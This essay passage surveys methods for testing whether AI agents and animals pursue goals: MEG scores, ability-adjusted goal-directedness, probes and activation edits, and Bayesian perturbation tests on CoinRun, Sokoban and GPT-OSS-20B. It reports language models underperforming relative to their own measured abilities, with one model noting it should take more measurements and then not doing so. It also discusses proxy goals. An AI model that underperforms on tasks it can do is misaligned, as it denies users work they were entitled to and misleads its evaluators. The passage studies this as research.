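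Allowing for false beliefs can even turn a failure into evidence for a goal. Suppose a man walks past an open tea shop to a café, finds it closed and goes home with nothing. He prefers either coffee or tea, with even odds beforehand. There is a 90 per cent chance that he thought the café was open, and he takes the best option, given his beliefs, 95 per cent of the time. If he prefers coffee, the chance that he walks to the café is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. If he prefers tea, it is 0.05. The probability that he wanted coffee is then

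0.86 / (0.86 + 0.05) ≈ 0.95.

An observer who assumed the walker knew the café was closed would treat the walk as a mistake, equally likely under either preference, and would learn nothing about his preference from it. The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows why a failed attempt can be good evidence of a goal when its direction fits what the agent probably believed.

Even an observer who knows that an agent plans with a model cannot always predict what the agent will do after a change. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on how much anyone can predict. In the doctor example, someone who knows a doctor's goal and sees that doctor treat everyone in the old ward can conclude only that the doctor believes more than half the patients are ill. In a ward where q is 0.3, the doctor will treat patients if he or she believes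 more than about 71 per cent are ill, and the observer cannot tell whether this is so. If q is above 0.5, the doctor will treat nobody, whatever proportion he or she believes are ill.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Other researchers have tried to measure how goal-directed an agent is. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a goal by how much better it predicts the agent's actions than random guessing does. To make predictions that do not assume perfect skill, they consider every level of success an agent could have. For each one, they take the most random policy that achieves it, because this assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. If m is one of these policies and the agent chooses among k actions, its maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is

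MEG = max over m of E[ Σ (ln m(d) − ln(1/k)) ],

where the sum runs over the agent's decisions d.

Their example is a mouse with cheese on its left or right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction is then an 80 per cent chance of moving towards the cheese, and since there are two directions, k is 2:

MEG = 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

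A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

A fault in the mouse's sense of smell can lower its score even if it always goes where it thinks the cheese is. The definition gives different results depending on whether the tester compares the mouse's movements with the cheese's true position or with what the mouse smells.

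| Mouse | Finds the cheese | MEG using the cheese's position | MEG using what the mouse smells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows an accurate sense of smell | 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Follows a sense of smell that is right 80% of the time | 80% | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Follows a useless sense of smell | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores the cheese and moves at random | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Follows a sense of smell that is always reversed | 0% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

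In the second row, the mouse seems half-hearted until the tester accounts for what it smells. In the third, its inability looks exactly like indifference, and accounting for smell doesn't help because nothing the mouse smells lets it do better than chance. The last row has the highest score although the mouse never finds the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues designed MEG to treat reliably missing a target like reliably reaching it, since neither is likely to be an accident. They note that one could give such behaviour a negative score instead, but a mouse with a reversed sense of smell would then appear to be avoiding cheese.

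MacDermott and colleagues also ran the measure on a small grid in which an agent has to reach a target without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the target, the best policy's score for reaching it fell, because succeeding at an easy task is weaker evidence that an agent is trying. By the same reasoning, if a perturbation makes an Atari game easier, an agent's success would be weaker evidence of a goal than success in a hard variant, though its failure would be more surprising.

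They warn that an agent may be goal-directed even when there is little evidence that it is. The score depends on the situations the tester observes the agent in, so it can change when the environment does. It also depends on which outcomes the tester considers. If the agent's own actions count as outcomes, every policy without randomness gets the highest score, because it can be described as aiming at exactly the actions it takes, much as in the first of Armstrong and Mindermann's three explanations.

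### Being bad at one's own goal

Adam Shimi has argued that a definition of goal-directedness should depend less on competence. If only the best possible policy for a goal counted as pursuing it, the Go program AlphaGo would not count as trying to win, because its successor AlphaZero beat it. Shimi proposed that a system is focused on a goal if its policy is close to any policy that reinforcement learning could produce with that goal as the reward, including through training that was short or had few resources.

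This definition allows for incompetence, but perhaps too much. An agent that A3C trained to maximise its Breakout score would by definition be fully focused on the score, however badly it played with a raised paddle and whatever its internal workings. Someone could also invent a learning method that produces any chosen policy when given a particular goal, so every policy would count as focused. The definition therefore needs to limit which learning methods are allowed, and Shimi did not have a satisfactory way to do this.

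*Goal-directedness*, an essay on imperfect reasoning and inaccurate beliefs, instead includes the agent's limitations in the explanation of its behaviour. When a wasp drowns in a trap baited with sugar water, the better explanation is that it wanted sugar and did not recognise the trap. If we judged goals only by how well they predict the result, we would instead conclude that it wanted to be in the trap. A weak chess player who loses most games presents the same problem, and the solution is to take into account how far ahead the player can calculate.

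The essay also shows how a limitation can make sensible behaviour look like a lack of interest. In its example, an animal cannot tell sweet berries, worth 2 points, from poisonous ones, worth −100. If more than 1 berry in 51 is poisonous, eating an unknown berry has a negative expected value, so the animal avoids them all. An observer who can tell the berries apart might wrongly conclude that the animal does not want the sweet ones.

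Limitations can excuse any failure unless someone measures them separately. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, did this by comparing an agent's result with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

GD = (R_agent − R_random) / (R_able − R_random).

R_agent is the agent's average result, R_random is the result of acting at random, and R_able is the result of an agent that fully uses the same abilities. Suppose random choices produce towers 15 centimetres high, the agent builds towers of 17 centimetres, and its abilities would allow 17.5. Its score is (17 − 15) / (17.5 − 15) = 0.8. If it built towers of 17.5 centimetres, it would score 1, even if a more capable agent could build higher ones.

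In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues gave eight language models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to the much newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a few simulated blocks and asked them to build the tallest possible tower from two of the blocks. The models could measure the blocks as often as they liked, but each measurement was inaccurate. To estimate R_able, the researchers first asked each model to find the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They added errors of that size to the heights of the blocks in the tower task and calculated how tall the model's tower would be if it chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

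Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then didn't. This looks like a motivational failure, because the model had shown elsewhere that it could do better. Everitt and colleagues checked that the difference was not explained by the larger task being longer. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level of its estimated ability.

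In another task, the models had to plan and build two towers of similar height despite random errors and distractions. None did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very highly because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were excellent at building when that was the whole task, but they did no better than the other models at the full task, so they scored lower. A tester who looked only at the finished towers could not have told whether a model lacked an ability or failed to use it.

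The method needs a task that divides into parts and an agent that understands how the parts fit together. It also measures only the goal in the instructions. A model trained to give short answers might take few measurements because it is pursuing brevity. The method would be hard to use on a Breakout network, because nobody can ask it to do one part of the game. A high score would not show that an agent represents a goal, since a lookup table that played tic-tac-toe perfectly would score 1.

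Another approach is to judge an agent's actions by what it seems to believe. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* used probes to reconstruct a language model's internal map of a grid, and compared the model's moves with the best moves on that map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid were correct on the reconstructed map. Some of these matches may be due to chance, because there are only four possible moves and more than one may be correct. The figure ranged from 88.4 per cent in fairly open grids to 37.4 per cent in the most maze-like ones. Still, it suggests that many of the mistakes came from a poor map rather than a lack of interest in the target.

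### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score describes how well a system fits the observer's model of it, and observers can choose different models. They note that if the grid has no cheese, every route is equally good, so the mouse's MEG is 0 whether it searches everywhere or wanders about. MEG is also 0 if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

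They also question whether a goal has a precise description. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese or relief from hunger, or it may want to keep the cheese from another mouse. The problem is harder with two mice. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to guess whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell before deciding what to do. Calculating the best strategy in such situations quickly becomes impractical.

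Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system does not remove the difficulty, because different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against looking inside networks in general, since a different method might have succeeded. In the Sokoban network, for instance, researchers used activations to find plans and changed the agent's behavior by editing them.

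One reply is that a measure can be useful even if it depends on the observer's assumptions. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to this, provided researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where appropriate. *Goal-directedness* goes further. It accepts this relativism and makes the observer's model of the world an explicit part of each explanation, so others can see how the result changes with a different model.

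Some of the examples also depend on leaving out the agent's abilities. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a stone that supposedly craves cheese but can do no better than stay still. They accept that Everitt and colleagues' approach might handle this case, because it estimates abilities separately. The formula gives the stone no score, because its best possible result equals its random result and the calculation would divide by zero. That seems right, since a test in which effort makes no difference can't show whether something is trying.

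Finally, observers can choose how to describe an agent's goal, but tests such as moving the coin in CoinRun show whether that description correctly predicts the agent's behavior.

If Rajcic and Søgaard are right, their objection also applies to the claim that a brittle agent has no goal. That claim depends on the observer's choice of outcome, model of the environment and estimate of the agent's abilities just as much as the claim that the agent has a goal.

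## Which pattern of responses would indicate a represented goal

We can test a claim about an agent's goal once the person making it says which outcome the agent pursues, in what environment and with what abilities. The table compares the main cases. The "link" is the requirement for success that failed: perception, model, skill or goal.

| Case | What changed | What failed | What survived | Which link broke | What is undecided |
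| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout network | Shapes appeared in the background | Nearly all scoring | Full play on translated frames | Perception | Whether it has goals or only reflexes |
| Simulated runner | Opponent lay in odd postures | Staying upright | Running, with the opponent's position masked | Perception or model | Whether it misread the posture or expected a tackle |
| Pong agents | Opponent's paddle stood still | Returning the ball | Most of one IMPALA agent's score | Perception or goal | Whether the paddle is a cue or a target |
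| Amidar agent | Segments were already filled, or the player started elsewhere | Covering the board | Very little | Perception or model | Where misreading ends and misprediction begins |
| CoinRun agent | The coin moved | Collecting the coin | Jumping and avoiding hazards | Goal, and perhaps perception of the coin | Whether it aims at anything |
| Maze mouse | The cheese moved | Reaching the cheese, in some mazes | Finding its way through new mazes | Control by the goal | Whether its cheese signal is more than perception |
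| Sokoban network | The board grew | Solving long levels | Solving shorter ones | Model (its planned routes faded out) | Whether any state could give it a different target |
| KataGo | Opponent set ring traps | Saving the ring | Its win condition and strong play elsewhere | Perception or model | Whether it miscounts liberties or mispredicts the capture |
| People in a platform game | New graphics hid familiar cues | Quick, safe play | Persistence | Model, and sometimes perception | How people with ingrained habits would do |
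| Digger wasp | Prey moved during the burrow visit | Skipping the repeat visit, in some wasps | Finding and returning the prey | Unknown | Whether it represents any outcome |
| Rats with long training | Food became unpleasant | Cutting back on pressing | Refusing the food | Control by the goal, or knowledge of what pressing does | Which of those two |

The entries for Breakout and Sokoban have the strongest support, because researchers repaired one part and performance recovered. Nobody has done anything comparable for the wasp. The table is also not what we would expect if collapse were a sign of having no goals. Two of the most complete collapses, in Breakout and the running game, went away when researchers changed the input. Where the goal itself is the most likely cause of failure, as in CoinRun, the maze and the rats, the agents kept most of their skills.

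### Six changes and five explanations

Cherep, Singh and Maes argue in *Position* (2026) that most evaluations of AI agents record how well an agent did but little about the process behind it. They recommend perturbing agents in environments built to bring out differences in behaviour.

Suppose a mouse has learned to fetch cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. The intended goal is the cheese, and the proxy goal is the corner. The next table shows what five explanations predict for each of six changes. It assumes that the mouse can make the necessary movements and has no faults except the one in the column heading.

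| Change | Reflex policy | Habit | Proxy goal | Intended goal, poor perception | Intended goal, false model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repaint the scene | Fails if its triggers look different | Fails if its triggers look different | Still goes to the corner | Fails until someone restores the old look | Still reaches the cheese |
| Move the cheese | Repeats its trained movements | Takes the old route | Goes to the corner | Misses cheese it cannot make out | Heads for the cheese, perhaps by a bad route |
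| Block the usual route | Pushes at the barrier or turns by a fixed rule | Pushes at first, then may search | Finds another way to the corner | Finds another way if it can see one | Tries routes that do not lead there |
| Make the cheese unpleasant | Runs as before | Runs as before but refuses to eat | Runs to the corner as before | Stays away if it recognises the cheese | Stays away if it knows where its route leads |
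| Change what actions do | Repeats old actions | Repeats old actions | Adjusts and reaches the corner | Adjusts and reaches cheese it can see | Repeats old actions until its model improves |
| Edit the suspected goal state | Has no consistent new destination | Changes other actions but not the habitual one | Goes to the new target instead of the corner | Seeks the new target if it can make it out | Seeks the new target, with the same mistakes |

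No row separates all five explanations. When the cheese becomes unpleasant, a mouse with only reflexes and a mouse that seeks the corner both keep running. To tell them apart, the experimenter would have to make the corner unpleasant too, without letting the mouse run there during that training. When the effects of actions change, a mouse with the right goal but an out-of-date model also makes the same first mistakes as a mouse with no goal. The learner with a successor representation made such mistakes when the rooms changed places.

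*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) distinguishes goal-directed behaviour from habit by the ability to generate actions in the direction of an objective. But a rat that presses a lever for food it refuses to eat also acts in the direction of the food. To count as goal-directed, its behaviour has to change when the value of the food does, which is why the fourth row matters so much.

To apply that row to a network with frozen weights, researchers could show a number beside each object during training and base the agent's reward on it. They could then test the agent on new combinations of objects and numbers. If it chose well the first time, it would be using the numbers to decide where to go, though a simple rule such as "head for the biggest number" might produce the same choices.

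The last row requires the experimenter to edit the goal without changing perception. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes an experiment on a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers edited its internal record of the board without changing the list of moves it was given, and it then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. This is good evidence that the network uses that record. But like the edits to the mouse's cheese signal, this edit changed what the network registered, not its goal.

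The best evidence that an agent represents a goal would be that it follows its target when the target moves, goes around obstacles, and stops pursuing the target once the target loses its value, all before it has had any reward in the new situation. Editing one internal state should redirect the agent to another target in all of these settings, while probes show that it still registers its surroundings correctly. Changes that do not affect the outcome, such as turning the whole maze on its side, should not affect its choice of target.

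### An invented detour in CoinRun

The CoinRun agent illustrates how such tests combine. It may move right out of habit, seek the wall at the end of the level, or seek the coin. The probabilities below are invented, and the three explanations start out equally likely.

First, the tester moves the coin onto a ledge, where an agent heading right would usually miss it, because Armstrong and colleagues found that agents often hit randomly placed coins by accident. The agent runs past the coin. An agent with only a habit of moving right is slightly less likely to do this than one seeking the wall, because it might get stuck before reaching the coin.

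In the next level, the coin is somewhere else, and the agent has to take the detour described earlier, going left to get past a barrier. It does this without any practice.

| Explanation | At the start | Chance of passing the coin | After passing it | Chance of the detour | After the detour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moves right | 0.33 | 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Seeks the end wall | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.7 | 0.89 |
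| Seeks the coin | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The figure of 0.53, for example, is 0.9 / (0.7 + 0.9 + 0.1). Running past the coin is strong evidence against the coin as a goal, but it does little to distinguish between the other two explanations, which the detour distinguishes much better.

If the agent jumped at the barrier instead, the chances would be 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9. The probability of the habit would rise to 0.64, and the probability of seeking the wall would fall to 0.27.

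The starting probabilities need not be equal. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that give more frequent feedback, so someone might start with 0.6 for moving right, 0.3 for seeking the wall and 0.1 for seeking the coin. After the same two results, the probability that the agent seeks the wall would still be 0.81.

Nobody has run the detour test, but Langosco and colleagues let agents reach a wall they could pass through, and they always kept going. Suppose the chance of this is 0.95 for an agent that moves right, 0.3 for one that seeks the wall and 0.5 for one that seeks the coin. If the three explanations again start out equally likely, adding this result to the other two lowers the probability that the agent seeks the wall from 0.89 to 0.73. That explanation is still the most probable of the three, although it predicts this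 result badly.

This suggests that the list of explanations is incomplete. An agent whose goal is to be as far right as possible would probably pass the coin (probability 0.9), go through the wall (0.95) and take the detour (0.7). If we add this goal to the list and start all four explanations with equal probability, it ends with a probability of 0.70, and seeking the wall ends with 0.22. Without the imagined detour, the new goal has 0.46 and the habit of moving right has 0.36, so the experiments that researchers have actually run leave open whether the agent has a goal at all.

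### A language model in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, first released in February 2026, reports behavioural tests and probes of one agent, GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model from OpenAI. The model received a grid drawn in text characters and instructions to reach the square marked G in as few steps as possible. It chose one step at a time.

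The researchers first checked that the model's choices depended on the task and not on incidental features of the drawing. They reflected or rotated the grids, exchanged rows for columns, or swapped the starting point with the target. None of these changes made a significant difference across 300 pairs of original and altered grids, but larger grids and denser walls made the model less accurate.

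The researchers also added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target in all 100 runs. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. A third layout had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model collected that key in 67.3 per cent of runs and reached the target in 71.4 per cent, compared with 75.5 per cent in the same grid without a key. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The key seems to have acted as a weak proxy goal alongside the goal in the instructions, though a reflex of moving towards keys would produce the same behaviour.

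The probes that reconstructed the model's internal map usually placed the model and its target within two squares of their true positions. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were among the best available on the reconstructed map. But going by the paper's averages, about 87 per cent were among the best in the real grid. The moves therefore fitted the real grid better than they fitted the map that was meant to explain them.

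Depending on grid size, 61 to 87 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the reconstructed map were right on the real grid. This is further evidence that the probes missed some of the information the model had. It weakens the study's conclusion that a poor map caused many of the model's mistakes, because an imperfect probe could also produce some of the apparent matches.

The researchers also replaced activations with ones recorded from a grid where the model or the target was somewhere else. Editing all layers at once always changed the next move, unlike the single-layer edits described earlier. The move stayed the same in the 144 control runs where it should have. However, these edits changed where the model or the target was, not what the model was trying to reach. Replacing the activations for the grid symbols at every layer is also similar to showing the model another grid.

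The target was G in all of these experiments. A revaluation test would be unusually easy to run on this agent because its goal comes from the instructions. Researchers could tell it that G is now a trap and K is the target, and look at its first move. They could then look for the activations that encode this part of the instructions, and check whether editing them redirects the agent while probes still decode the correct locations of G and K.

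In another version, fog hid each part of the grid until the model came near it. GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model at the time, also headed for known dead ends and went back and forth unnecessarily. The researchers left this version out of the main study because they could not tell whether the failures came from a lack of ability or a lack of goal-directedness. The instructions had not changed, so it would be odd to say that the fog removed the models' goal.

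### When to conclude that an agent has no goal

Some results should persuade us that an agent has no goal. The tester must first show that the agent registers each change and can perform the movements it needs. If the agent then failed all six kinds of test, showed no sign of pursuing some other outcome, and had no internal state that would redirect its actions when edited, a reflex policy would be by far the best explanation.

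The search for an internal state adds less than one might think. Suppose that, when such a state exists, the search finds it 60 per cent of the time, and that it never finds one that isn't there. An unsuccessful search then lowers even odds to

0.4 / (0.4 + 1) ≈ 0.29.

Suppose also that an agent with a goal would fail the behavioural tests with probability 0.1 after the checks, and an agent without one with probability 0.95. Assuming the two results are independent, together they give

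(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.04.

Searches sometimes miss what is there, as the single-layer edits of GPT-OSS-20B and the first probes of the Sokoban network showed. Anyone who reports finding no goal should therefore try the same method on a network known to have one, such as a network trained to fetch whichever object a cue indicates.

The Craftax agent comes closest to meeting this standard, but nobody has run the behavioural tests on it, and the search for its goals used simple probes. The Pong agents that choose moves with a decision tree would be easier to check, since a person could read the whole tree and see whether anything in it represents an outcome.

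### Could a large enough reflex policy pass?

No set of tests can show that an agent has a goal, because a large enough reflex policy could contain the right response to every test. Shah's lookup table fails when three in a row loses, but someone could add a second table for the reversed rules.

The size of the table then becomes part of the evidence. Tic-tac-toe has eight possible winning lines. If the tester can choose which of them count, there are 2⁸ = 256 versions of the game. A table for all of them could need 256 × 19,683 entries, or about five million. The minimax player needs only a list of the eight lines with the winning ones marked. If a table covers half the versions and the tester picks ten at random after the table is finished, the chance that it covers all ten is less than 1 in 1,000.

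If a trained network plays well under rules it never encountered in training, it can't be repeating responses that were rewarded under those rules. Either the responses it learned under other rules happen to suit the new ones, which becomes less likely with each different test it passes, or some part of the network computes what to do.

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this reasoning into the comparison of agents and devices that Langosco and colleagues later used. They applied it to a triangle moving on a grid with four balloons. A device followed one of about 10¹⁴ rules for reacting to its last move and to what was in front of it, while an agent headed for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. They assigned the two categories equal probability at the start.

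When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation was more than 900 times as probable as the device explanation. On another run it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, and the agent explanation was still nearly 100,000 times as probable, because local reactions could not easily explain the route. Clumsiness therefore does not imply a lack of goals under this method. The device explanation was more probable for running in circles and for following walls.

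A triangle that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another looked like an agent only when the calculation allowed goals to change along the way; with a single goal throughout, the device explanation fit better. As in the CoinRun example, failing to consider the right kind of goal can make an agent with goals look as if it had none.

Orseau and colleagues also consider a version that includes every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. In that version, a device can imitate any agent if it contains a general program that computes what an agent with a given goal would do. Including this program adds only a fixed length, so the evidence can favour the agent explanation only up to a limit, however long the observation lasts. They suggest also penalising programs that need a lot of computing time, which greatly reduces the problem.

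A device of this kind would pass every test, but only because it contains the agent's reasoning. It would therefore have what the sceptic said was missing, even if we called it a reflex policy. Behaviour alone cannot rule out every alternative, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave, but examining the internal mechanism can distinguish some of them. Changing one mark in the minimax player's list of winning lines alters its play in every position where that line matters. To get the same effect in an ordinary table, someone would have to rewrite thousands of entries.

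The five-million-entry table is a harder case, because it would need the current rules as an input. Changing that input would redirect its play, so the table has a represented goal by the definition used for the thermostat. Some readers will find this absurd, presumably because they think having a goal also requires working out how to reach it. That is a reasonable but stricter definition.

The practical test for a trained network is whether a short description predicts much of its behaviour. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* used a single set of 57 numbers to predict the preferences of 298 maze agents from their training histories, although each network has about 4.8 million weights. The agents' responses are clearly not arbitrary. But a simple reflex could also produce such preferences, so the result supports a goal in the behavioural sense more than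 a represented one.

### Goals that come in degrees

If goals come in degrees, as Nagel thought, it may seem pointless to ask which results show that an agent has one. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) describes a view of this kind, Dennett's "intentional stance". On this view, whether a system is a goal-directed agent is not a fact independent of observers, and we can only say how well that description fits. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how strong a want must be to count, and whether wanting cheese tomorrow is still wanting cheese.

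The tests are useful even if having a goal is a matter of degree. Testers can report how many kinds of obstacle an agent gets around, how often a worthless object distracts it, and how reliably an edit redirects it. For example, how often GPT-OSS-20B picked up useless keys is more informative than a verdict on whether reaching G was really its goal.

Such figures need a comparison with chance. When Bush and colleagues edited the plan for a box in the Sokoban network's first layer, instead of its final one, the agent pushed the box along the intended route in 56.2 per cent of attempts. Random edits had the same effect in 31.5 per cent of attempts, which makes the first figure less impressive than it looks alone.

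A single overall score could hide the difference between having a represented goal and having a wide range of skilful behaviour. Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on the borderline, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. Yet its dial controls the outcome completely, so it has a clear represented goal, though its range of behaviour is very narrow. They also mention the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which picks moves without looking ahead. "It wants to win" describes the network's play far more briefly than a list of its weights would, but the network need not contain any state that someone could set to losing. It may therefore have a wide range of skilful behaviour and no represented goal.
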